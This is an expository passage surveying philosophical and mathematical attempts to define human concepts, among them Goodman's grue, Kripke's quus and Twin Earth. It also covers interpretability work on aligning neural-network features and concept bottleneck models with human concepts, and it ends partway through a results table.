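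Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) help explain the mismatch in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Different runs may also represent the same structure with different directions. For example, one run might cover a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count all six as unshared even though both sets cover the same plane. For a circular concept such as the days of the week, the plane would be a better unit than any of the directions.

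### When data can settle the hidden concepts

Statisticians call a hidden variable identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine it, apart from permitted changes such as rescaling or reordering the variables. Without further assumptions, hidden concepts are often not identifiable. Suppose two independent concepts, u and v, each follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Then (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that uses these mixtures can generate exactly the same observations, so no amount of data will show which pair is correct.

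Data collected under different known conditions can help. Let p₀(c) and p₁(c) be the probability densities of a hidden concept c under two conditions, such as text from cookery books and text from novels. Suppose a rival model uses a different hidden variable, c′, but generates the same observations under both conditions, and that in each model the observations determine the hidden variable. Then c′ must be some function of c, and

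log [p₁(c)/p₀(c)] = log [p′₁(c′)/p′₀(c′)].

If both models use bell curves of fixed width and the condition changes only the average, each side is a straight-line function of its variable. The rival model's c′ can therefore differ from c only in its zero point and scale, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

With several concepts, enough varied conditions of this kind determine the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift, but the map may still mix them. Separating them requires more information, such as a condition known to change one concept and leave the others alone. Park's word pairs provide that kind of information for gender, but it comes from the person who chose the pairs. Even with such information, two models that agree under every observed condition can disagree under a new one, unless the assumptions connect the new condition to the old ones.

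Language models face a similar problem, since different internal vectors can produce the same predictions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, whether a concept is linear may depend on a model's predictions and not on how training happened to store it. Sparse autoencoders mostly lack labelled conditions and rely on sparsity instead. Yao and colleagues note that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not generally remove it, which is consistent with the differences between autoencoders trained with different random seeds.

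Identifiability theorems show that the variables that generated the data can be recovered if certain assumptions hold. People's concept of a dog may be one of those variables, but the theorems can't establish that it is.

### Words stored with their roles

If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. A network could avoid this with separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need a feature for every word in every position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative that Paul Smolensky, one of its authors, introduced in 1987.

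In this scheme, each word has a vector and so does each role, such as subject or object. A word in a role is represented by the grid of numbers obtained by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. A sentence is represented by the sum of these grids. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the first grid by the subject's vector gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats".

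McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this form, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations of several networks, including seven large language models. Their main test used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced the activations for the variable part of each prompt with the formula's output and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. With roles suited to the task, average accuracy was at most 2.36% below the model's own. A formula that gave every word the same role did worse on all six tasks.

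The researchers also edited the activations. For "The spy helped the clever poet", they could subtract "clever" as a description of the object and add it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended in 90.3% of cases on average. For almost every network, the formula also worked well above chance on word-role pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This would be hard to explain if the networks stored each pair independently of the others.

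The researchers chose the roles by hand, and most of the inputs followed fixed templates, so the results may not extend to ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues also cite evidence that networks often fail on new combinations. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop this structure only for combinations in its training data.

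The study is good evidence that networks can combine parts systematically, which a definition of human concepts must also explain. But besides keeping track of who chased whom, people expect pet birds to talk, though not pets or birds in general. The formula alone does not explain this, because a word in a given role always contributes the same amount, whatever the other words are. Other parts of a network could make the necessary adjustments, but these experiments did not test whether they do.

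### From a feature to a human concept

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on text about dogs and names it "dog". The feature shows that the network's activations distinguish such text from other text. If changing the feature also changes what the network writes about dogs, the network uses that information. The feature may still have a different boundary from anyone's concept of a dog. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature for words beginning with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. An "animal" feature might likewise fail to activate on text about dogs, and a researcher who read only the passages that activate it would not notice.

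A feature's level of activity may be just as hard to interpret. If a "bird" feature responds weakly to a penguin, that could mean that a penguin is not a typical bird, that the network is unsure whether the text is about a bird, or that the text hardly mentions one. People distinguish these cases. Designers can instead make a network's reasoning pass through named concepts, as in concept bottleneck models, but those concepts can also carry information that their names do not suggest.

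The choice of labels matters even more for an evaluative concept. To fit a probe for fairness, a researcher must first decide whether an equal split of the $80 counts as fair. Another researcher with the opposite view could fit a different probe to the same activations. Both probes might work, because representing what each side would say helps a network predict text written by many people. Each direction would then be evidence of what some people call fair, but the probe's accuracy would not be a reason to prefer their view.

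## Arguments that no mathematical definition can succeed

Every proposal so far leaves something out, such as which features count or what ties a concept to a particular person. Supporters can treat these gaps as unfinished work, but several philosophers have argued that no amount of work will fill them. Saul Kripke's argument about rules would, if sound, defeat every definition, mathematical or not. The other arguments exclude only some definitions, such as those that rely only on similarity or only on what is inside a person's head.

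### The ugly duckling

Many theories treat a concept as a group of similar things. In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem suggesting that all things are equally similar unless some features count for more than others. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

Suppose three birds are on a lake. Anna is a white swan in front, Bella is a white swan behind, and Carl is a grey duckling, also behind. Two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same birds. There are then eight predicates, one for each set of birds, including the empty set and the set of all three. Each pair of birds shares exactly two predicates. One is the predicate that is true of every bird, and the other is "white" for Anna and Bella, "behind" for Bella and Carl, and "white if and only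 if in front" for Anna and Carl. This last predicate is true of Anna because she is both white and in front, and of Carl because he is neither.

The same is true for any number n of objects. A set that contains two given objects may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such sets, whichever two objects we choose.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

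1. Any two different things satisfy the same number of predicates in common, and each satisfies that same number that the other does not.
2. Every predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.
4. So any two different things resemble each other to the same degree.

Suppose we measure how much two birds resemble each other by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. Every pair of birds then scores 2/6, or one third.

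Blumson shows that it is hard to find a general rule for which properties to keep, which is a problem for the obvious reply that "white if and only if in front" is not a real property. If we keep every predicate that is true of something, the score stays at one third. If we keep only the most specific predicates, no two different things share any, and the score is always zero. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted "red and square" as a property, provided something is both, but rejected "red or square". But a thing is red exactly when it is either red, or red and square. "Red" is therefore an "or" combination of two properties, and Armstrong has to reject it unless "red" and "red and square" are the same property. The same reasoning leaves each thing with at most one property, so the score is zero again.

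Blumson concludes that we should keep all the properties but weight them differently, so that "white" can count for more than "white if and only if in front". He proposes some logical rules for the weights. For example, "red and square" must weigh at least as much as "red". But these rules do not determine the weights.

### Where the weights could come from

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. This account helps with physical kinds, but Blumson points out that everyday objects do not typically resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. A definition of "game" in terms of mass and charge would be very long, and so would those of countless groupings that nobody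 uses.

Another option is to weight properties by simplicity. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats each property as a program that generates a set of things, and gives a program of length |p| the weight exp(−β|p|). Short programs get most of the weight when β is large, but when β is zero all programs count equally and the ugly duckling result returns.

Suppose that, for the three birds, a predicate's weight halves with each term in it. "White" has one term and a weight of 1/2. "White if and only if in front" has three terms, counting "if and only if" as one, and a weight of 1/8. Anna is now more like Bella than like Carl. But a predicate's length depends on which terms are basic, as with "quix" in the number game. Instead of "white", a mind might have the basic term "whont", for anything that is either both white and in front or neither. It would then need three terms,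 "whont if and only if in front", to express "white", and for that mind Anna would be more like Carl than like Bella.

"Whont" works like Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and grue.

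*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists possible faults in "grue", including that it refers to a time and that it is unnatural. The reference to time is not decisive, because the colours can be relabelled, as the hues in a conceptual space can, so that "green" becomes the word that mentions a date.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve the puzzle. Human habits do seem a strange guide to the colour of unseen emeralds, but they are good evidence of which features people use, which is all a definition of human concepts has to specify. People's beliefs about how the world works are good evidence too. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) describes these beliefs as organising people's concepts.

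People's judgments of similarity can also mislead researchers who try to infer the features from them. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a method for recovering qualities such as colours using only information about which experiences are partly similar. His rule assigned a shared quality to each group in which every pair is similar and to which nothing can be added without including a dissimilar pair. Goodman found cases where this rule fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates them with coloured bars. Suppose one bar is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is green and red. Each pair shares a colour, so the rule assigns a common quality to all three, although no colour appears in all of them. The rule can also miss a real colour, for example if green appears only with black. Philosophers disagree about how serious these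 failures are. Graded judgments from many comparisons, like those in the THINGS data, contain much more information than Carnap's method used, but the dimensions that researchers find in them are still hypotheses.

A more ambitious aim is to find weights that would suit any mind. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction weights every computable hypothesis by program length, so that a single predictor could learn any computable pattern. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents this as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements concerning computability, and generalises an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that it fails. For any computable method of predicting a string of 0s and 1s, one can write a program that runs the method and always prints the digit to which the method gives the lower probability. The resulting pattern is computable, but the method gets every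 digit wrong. So no mind that works by computation can learn every computable pattern. Such a mind has to favour some patterns over others, and a definition of its concepts has to specify which.

The ugly duckling theorem therefore rules out any definition that starts from similarity and treats all features alike. A definition can still succeed if it specifies which features people use and how much weight they give each one.

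### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out an argument that he found in Wittgenstein, although many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held it. Suppose that Tom has never added a number as large as 57.

1. All of Tom's past answers fit addition. They also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.
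2. Tom's instructions to himself do not settle which operation he meant. If he says that adding means counting two heaps together, someone can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.
3. His dispositions do not settle it either. He would make mistakes with some numbers, and others are too long for him to read in a lifetime.
4. No other fact about Tom settles it.
5. So no fact about Tom makes 125, and not 5, the answer to 68 + 57 that accords with what he meant.

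The same argument applies to "dog". Everything a person has ever called a dog also fits "dog, unless born after 2040". If Kripke's argument is sound, no definition can specify what it is for a person to have the concept of a dog. But it would also follow that nobody means anything by any word, so the argument is no more a problem for mathematical definitions than for ordinary ones.

The best reply is to restrict the possible meanings. Addition is simpler than quus, and Lewis would add that it is more natural. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact. Lewis's view avoids this objection because it makes naturalness part of what meaning is. On this view, what makes it true that Tom meant addition is that addition is the most natural operation that fits his use of "plus" well enough. There is therefore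 a fact about what Tom meant, even if nobody knows it.

The reply fails if "use" covers only what people have done so far. Every fourth year from 1904 to 2096 is a leap year, so "every fourth year" fits all the leap years that anyone now alive has lived through. But 2100 will not be a leap year, and people who know the calendar would say so. The definition therefore has to count what people would say about cases they have not met. Many people would get 2100 wrong, so the definition also has to specify whose answers count. Restricting the possible meanings is a reasonable answer to Kripke, but it requires a measure of simplicity or naturalness, and the ugly duckling theorem shows that someone has to choose that measure.

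### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) is about meanings that fit everything people have said or ever would say. Quine imagines a linguist who visits people whose language nobody has translated and notices that they say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past.

1. The only evidence for what "gavagai" means is how people use it in observable circumstances.
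2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life.
3. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" does not help, because the linguist can translate "the same as" as "part of the same rabbit as" and fit the answers equally well.
4. So the evidence does not determine whether "gavagai" means "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage".

Quine thought that there was nothing more to meaning than such evidence, so he concluded that no further fact determines which translation is correct.

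He later gave a more general version that changes the reference of every word at once. Let "Fido" refer to the whole universe except Fido, and let "is a dog" apply to anything that is the whole universe except one dog. "Fido is a dog" is still true. If we reinterpret every other name and predicate in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. The pattern of true and false sentences therefore cannot determine what the words refer to.

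One can again reply by restricting which models count, as the conditions on natural latents do. Psychology also supports a restriction on human concepts, since young children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object and not one of its parts. A definition can use this evidence about which concepts people start with, even if the linguist's evidence fits several translations.

Another reply is to accept Quine's conclusion and ask less of a definition. Goodman held that a definition only has to preserve structure. In one of his examples, a point can be defined as a certain set of straight lines or as a certain set of nested spheres. The two sets are different objects, but points defined either way stand in matching relations, so both definitions serve geometry equally well. A definition of "dog" might likewise be correct only up to a translation that preserves structure. Quine's argument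 would then exclude a unique definition but allow a family of equivalent ones.

Accepting rival interpretations is safe only if they never give different results. Translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit part" gives the same results, provided the rest of the translation changes to match. But addition and quus give different answers for 68 and 57, namely 125 and 5.

### Twin Earth

In his best-known argument, from "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagines a distant planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, a long one that he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry, a man named Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on the other planet.

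1. Oscar and his duplicate are in the same internal state, s. (A real duplicate would contain water, but a similar story about some other substance would avoid that complication.)
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ, while his duplicate's applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
3. A function cannot give two different results for the same input.
4. So no function of a person's internal state alone gives the extension of "water".

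Putnam also argued that ordinary speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of both was roughly "a large deciduous tree". Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other people could identify them. The same reliance explains why the patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken about arthritis, rather than correctly using a private concept.

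If Putnam is right, a region in someone's similarity space or a direction in a neural network cannot determine an extension, because each is internal. But a mathematical definition can also include the environment. If s is the internal state and e is the environment, including the local substances and the community's experts, then the extension is f(s, e). For "water", this gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth.

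Some philosophers also want a kind of content that Oscar and his duplicate have in common, which they call narrow content. We can define it from the same function by keeping s fixed:

g(e) = f(s, e).

This g takes an environment and gives an extension. Both men have the same g, which is roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid found around here". Specifying f is difficult because someone has to decide which parts of the environment matter and who counts as an expert.

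Putnam's claim about Oscar's word also rests on intuition, and the evidence from ordinary speakers is mixed. Barbara Malt's findings about the word "water" suggest that chemistry does not settle what people call water. But the argument works if hidden chemistry makes any difference to the word's extension, and the elm example does not depend on chemistry.

### Several kinds of thing under one name

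In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that the science of the mind has no use for a general theory of concepts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific category is useful only if its members share many properties that scientists can discover and generalise about.
2. People store at least three kinds of knowledge about a category such as dogs: a prototype, remembered examples and a causal theory.
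3. The mind acquires and uses these in different ways, and they have little in common.
4. So "concept" is not a useful scientific category, and psychologists should stop using it.

In hybrid theories, the three are instead parts of one concept. Someone might use a prototype to recognise a dog quickly and a causal theory to decide about a strange case. Machery objects that the parts of one concept should work together, but a prototype and a theory can give opposite answers about the same object and leave the person undecided.

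Pluralists such as Daniel Weiskopf accept that concepts have several different structures but deny that this makes the category of concepts useless. Sundials and quartz watches have almost no parts in common, but we group them together because they both tell the time. Concepts may similarly belong together because people use all of them to classify things, draw inferences and build thoughts.

Machery's argument excludes only a mathematical definition that assigns the same type of object to every concept and does not explain what the concepts have in common. One could write a hybrid concept as a list of three objects, perhaps a point, a set of examples and a causal model, together with a rule for when to use each. If Machery is right that there is no single category, each of the three kinds could have its own exact definition. It is also unclear whether Machery's three kinds of knowledge are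 concepts at all, since Peacocke would probably call them conceptions.

### Vagueness

Arguments from vagueness often combine two claims that need different replies. One is that an exact definition has to misrepresent an inexact concept:

1. A mathematical definition settles exactly how far a concept applies in every case.
2. A vague concept leaves some cases unsettled, and does not even settle exactly which cases those are.
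3. So a mathematical definition of a vague concept misrepresents it.

But an exact theory can describe an inexact thing. A meteorologist can record the density of a cloud at every point without claiming that the cloud has a sharp edge. Similarly, supervaluation theory describes "tall" with a range of possible cut-offs, from 170 to 180 cm.

But this range has sharp ends too. According to the model, a man of 170 cm is a borderline case, while a man a millimetre shorter is clearly not tall, and no speaker draws that line. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. A theorist can reply that the sharp ends belong to the notation, just as the thickness of a border on a map does not represent a strip of land. This reply is reasonable, provided the theorist also specifies which parts of the model to take literally.

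The other claim concerns length. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* argues that a concept with an untidy history may have only local definitions, each suited to one kind of situation, and warns against extending them further. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Some game theorists accept betrayal as the rational choice even against an exact copy of oneself, although the copy would presumably make the same choice. According to the post, a formal definition has here replaced the concept it was meant to capture.

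Commenters on the post disagree about how much follows from it. One points out that it is hard to prove that no short definition exists, and offers "playing Pareto-better equilibria" as a short definition of cooperation. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. It is Pareto-better than another if somebody does better and nobody does worse. The commenter accepts that other sensible definitions would conflict with this one, for example over whether two people with identical interests are cooperating when they coordinate. Mathematicians also have conflicting definitions for comparing the sizes of sets. There are more whole numbers than even numbers if a set is always larger than any of its proper parts, but equally many if two sets are the same size whenever one can pair off their members. Both definitions are exact and useful, and nobody needs to choose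 between them permanently.

Another commenter thinks replacing a vague concept is better than defining it. Mathematicians once reasoned about functions and polyhedra without exact definitions, and when they ran into difficulties they developed new concepts that worked better. This is good advice for mathematicians, but someone who wants to know what people mean by "fair" won't find out by replacing the concept.

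People manage without universal definitions partly because they can ask each other what they mean. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) try to formalise this process in *Alignment Games*. Suppose a client asks a designer to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer adds cartoons and bright colours, but the client wanted bold shapes and fewer words. The framework describes each person's interpretation as a list of eight components, including the attributes they consider relevant, the values they prefer for each, constraints and priorities. The client can change the designer's interpretation directly, by saying that readability matters more than novelty, or indirectly, by asking the designer to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway. The two interpretations only have to be close enough for the task, not identical.

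This supports the idea that formal notation can describe local, negotiated meanings, but it is weaker evidence that negotiation works. Subramonyam and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that people routinely repair misunderstandings, and they say that their three detailed examples reinterpret problems with existing software and are "not evaluations". The framework lists the ways two interpretations can differ, but it provides no way to measure how large a difference is or to determine when it becomes too large.

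Negotiation can also lead people to understand each other without agreeing. The two people who earned $80 could each learn exactly what the other means by "fair" and still have to decide how to divide the money.

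## Definitions of a faithful map between human and machine concepts

It might be possible to define a faithful map between human and machine concepts without first defining what a concept is, just as a cook who speaks French and English can check a translated recipe without a theory of meaning. The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist. Several groups of computer scientists have instead tried to specify what a translation must preserve.

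### Turning one knob at a time

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Emanuele Marconato, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso describe a world with two observers, a machine and a person. Facts about a scene, which they call generative factors and write as G, cause an observation X, such as a photograph. The machine turns the photograph into a list of numbers, M. The person turns it into values of their own concepts, H, such as the colour and shape of an object. H can differ from G. For example, the wavelengths of light in a scene help cause the photograph, but a colour-blind person cannot tell some of them apart. H also belongs to one person, so a doctor's H differs from a patient's.

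The machine communicates with the person through a list of variables Z, which may be part of M or something researchers compute from M. The person needs to be able to name these variables after their own concepts without changing what the names mean. Marconato and colleagues picture this as a game in which the person has a knob for each concept and a dial for each machine variable. If the person turns only the colour knob and one dial moves, they can name that dial "colour".

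In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, the map is aligned if every machine variable has the form

Zⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the one human concept that goes with variable j, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the variable's response. There are two conditions:

1. Isolation: as long as its own concept stays fixed, Zⱼ does not change, even if somebody forces the other concepts to take new values. Every human concept must have at least one machine variable.
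2. Monotonicity: as the concept's value increases, the average value of Zⱼ either always rises or always falls.

Someone who thinks in Celsius could use a dial marked in Fahrenheit, and a machine may have dials for both scales. The person could also use a dial whose reading falls as the temperature rises, because they can see that it runs backwards.

Monotonicity is a fairly weak requirement. A dial could fluctuate widely and still satisfy it if its average reading rose with the temperature, but a person could then learn very little from a single reading. The condition also preserves order but not boundaries. A machine could rank objects from least to most like furniture exactly as a person does, yet use a different cutoff for what counts as furniture.

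### Colour plus shape

Suppose that colour runs from 0 for blue to 1 for red, that shape runs from 0 for square to 1 for round, and that a machine stores

Z₁ = colour + shape and Z₂ = colour − shape.

A red square gives (1, 1) and a blue circle gives (1, −1). The machine has lost nothing, because

colour = (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 and shape = (Z₁ − Z₂)/2.

A linear probe could therefore read both concepts perfectly, but isolation fails. If an object stays red but changes from square to round, Z₁ rises from 1 to 2 and Z₂ falls from 1 to 0. Z₁ is also the same for a red square and a blue circle, so neither "colour" nor "shape" is the right name for it.

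Marconato and colleagues describe a test that detects this. It fits a linear rule that predicts the human concepts from the machine variables, then checks whether each variable helps to predict only one concept. In this example, the predictions are perfect, but each variable has weights of equal size for colour and shape, which is the worst possible result. A perfect score guarantees both isolation and monotonicity. A lower score does not show that either fails, because an aligned variable may respond nonlinearly.

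A researcher could repair the map by computing colour and shape from the two formulas and showing the person those values instead. The new variables are aligned, although nothing inside the network has changed. Alignment is therefore a property of the variables the person sees, and a researcher must check separately whether those variables reflect how the network works. Marconato and colleagues reserve the word "faithfulness" for this second property.

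The repair is easy because the mixture is linear. If an arbitrary reversible rule had mixed several yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that undoing it could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, where ℓ is the number of concepts, or about a million examples for 20 concepts. If the variables were already aligned, about 20 examples would be enough to match them to the concepts, by changing each concept once.

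### Why disentanglement is not enough

A representation is disentangled if each component carries information about at most one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to isolation, so alignment requires monotonicity in addition to disentanglement. Suppose a dial responds only to the temperature of a kettle, but reads 3 at 20 degrees, 1 at 40, 4 at 60 and 2 at 80. The dial is disentangled but not monotonic. Each reading identifies one of the four temperatures, but a person who had seen all four readings could not predict the reading at 70 degrees.

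Monotonicity makes sense only for values that have an order, and circles, squares and triangles have none. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks of variables. Each block of machine variables must respond to only one block of human concepts, but variables within a block may mix. For example, a machine could record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left and right, up and down. They replace monotonicity with the requirement that the response be reversible and simple enough for the person to anticipate.

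With this extension, the sum and difference of colour and shape now pass the isolation condition if colour and shape form one block, and the map is aligned if a person can follow it. Marconato and colleagues say that the concepts in a block should be "semantically compatible", which excludes a block made of nose shape and sky colour, but they regard compatibility as a question for psychology. A single block containing every human concept would satisfy isolation trivially. The definition would then depend almost entirely on what a person can follow, which only user studies can establish.

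### Concepts that affect one another

Heating a piece of metal changes its colour. If a machine has one variable for the metal's temperature and another for its colour, heating the metal should change both variables, and painting it should change only the colour variable. Marconato and colleagues show that the variables behave this way under a block-aligned map without any extra condition, because each variable responds to the current value of its own concept, however that value came about.

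A machine may also have its own model of causes. Suppose the variables in this model are named correctly, but the model has no link between temperature and colour. If someone raises the temperature in the model, the colour stays the same, so the machine would be wrong about what would happen if the metal were hotter. To exclude such cases, Marconato and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they call an aligned causal abstraction. Changing a human concept, working out the consequences and then translating them must give the same result as translating the change first and then working out its consequences in the machine's model. De Blanc required something similar of his maps between an agent's old and new models.

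Logical relations between human concepts are harder to accommodate. Isolation requires the "dog" variable to stay the same when somebody changes "animal" while holding "dog" fixed. But nothing can stop being an animal and remain a dog. Putting "dog" and "animal" in one block avoids this impossible test, but "poodle", "mammal" and many other concepts would then have to join them, and isolation requires less as the block grows.

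### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to build the map into the machine. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. One part of the network predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and another part, usually a weighted sum, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a model that distinguishes gulls from terns might first estimate how white a bird's back is and how gull-like its shape is. A user can see which concepts affected the answer and correct any that the network got wrong.

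Designers usually train the concepts on labelled examples and check their accuracy, but even an accurate concept can carry information about something else, which researchers call leakage. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with dSprites, a set of images, each showing a white shape (a sprite) on a black background. They train a network to predict a sprite's shape and size, with full labels for both and every sprite in the centre of the image. They then freeze this part of the network and train a classifier to tell from the two predicted concepts whether a sprite is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. The classifier does better than chance, even though shape and size have nothing to do with position.

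Isolation has failed because training never required the network's scores to stay the same when a sprite moved. The network might give a square a squareness score of 0.9 near one corner and 0.8 near the other. Both scores are high enough to count as "square", so accuracy is unaffected, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the two positions apart.

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concepts improve the best possible prediction of an answer that should not depend on them. If half the sprites are near each of two corners, the uncertainty about the corner is one bit without the concepts. If the concepts let a classifier predict the corner with 80% confidence, and it is right 80% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

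They prove that concepts that carry no information about position have no leakage on this task. They also claim the converse, that zero leakage means no information about position, but the argument uses a standard inequality in the wrong direction. For example, a "shape" variable might record how far a sprite is to one side of the diagonal between the two corners. If the sprites are spread evenly over the image, this variable doesn't help predict which corner is nearer, though it would help answer other questions about position. A test for leakage on one task therefore can't establish that a concept carries no unintended information.

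Researchers also disagree about the cause of leakage. In an example from Marton Havasi and colleagues, a model must distinguish cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur", which both animals have. Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to the use of continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to the failure to isolate each concept from everything else. These explanations are compatible, since a continuous score can carry extra information and poor isolation lets that information in. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove most of the capacity for extra information, but the network's mistakes about tails could still depend on the animal.

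### Translations that commute with inference

Pietro Barbiero and colleagues start from reasoning in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. Let m be the machine's rule for getting from inputs to an answer, h the person's rule, and τ a translation from the machine's terms into the person's. The machine is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Mathematicians say that the two routes commute, meaning that they give the same result. Suppose the possible digits are 0 and 1, and the machine is given a black zero. It records 0 for "one" and 0 for "red", and outputs 1 for "even". Translating the output gives "even". Translating the inputs gives "not one and not red", and the person infers "even" from that.

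Checking every input is impractical, because even 100 black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. But the person must then know that the translation of each concept is sound, meaning that it applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") is not.

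Commuting does not ensure that the machine's labels are correct. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a machine has variables labelled "nulla", "unum" and "par", Latin for zero, one and even. When the input is a zero, "unum" switches on, "nulla" stays off, and the machine outputs "par". If one translates "unum" as "zero", "nulla" as "one" and "par" as "even", both routes lead to "even". This translation correctly describes what each variable responds to, but anyone who relied on the Latin labels would misread the machine.

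Sometimes the reasoning alone cannot show which translation is right. Suppose a machine must say whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are the same. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets every answer right. A person who sees only its variables and answers would find that both the correct translation and the swapped one commute. Barbiero and colleagues call such cases reasoning shortcuts. They also note that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user, which raises the worry that a flexible enough translation would fit anything.

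Barbiero and colleagues define a concept, which Marconato and colleagues do not. Their definition pairs a set of sentences T with a set of objects M, where M contains exactly the objects that satisfy every sentence in T, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of every object in M. In their example, the five objects are a red 1, a black 1, a red 0, a black 0 and something red that is not a digit. The sentence "red" and the three red objects form a concept.

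But in this small collection, "zero" and "even" are true of the same two objects, so the definition makes them a single concept. Adding a 2 would separate them. The definition specifies the type of a concept and when two concepts are the same, but only after somebody has supplied the objects, the sentences and the facts about which objects satisfy which sentences. For human concepts, those facts are most of what a definition has to explain.

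### Matching the vectors or matching the concepts

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish translation from concept consistency, both of which researchers call alignment. Suppose two vision models process the same picture, and each has its own sparse autoencoder. Translation succeeds if the second autoencoder can decode the first one's list of features into the second model's vector for that picture. Concept consistency holds if both autoencoders produce the same list.

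If each autoencoder rebuilds its own model's vectors perfectly, and no two lists decode to the same vector, then translation and concept consistency imply each other. But different lists can decode to the same vector, as when one contains "blue square" and the other contains "blue" and "square". Translation could then be perfect even though the concepts differ.

Each property can hold picture by picture or only in distribution, which makes four conditions. Matching in distribution is much weaker than matching picture by picture, because it requires only that the translated vectors or lists have the right overall pattern. If half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, a map that swapped cats and dogs might preserve the overall pattern exactly.

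Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders on three vision models with different objectives and scored the results. Each score averages several tests, such as whether an edit to a concept in one model has the intended effect in another. Higher scores are better.

| Trained for | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding each model's own vectors | 0.137 | 0.000 |
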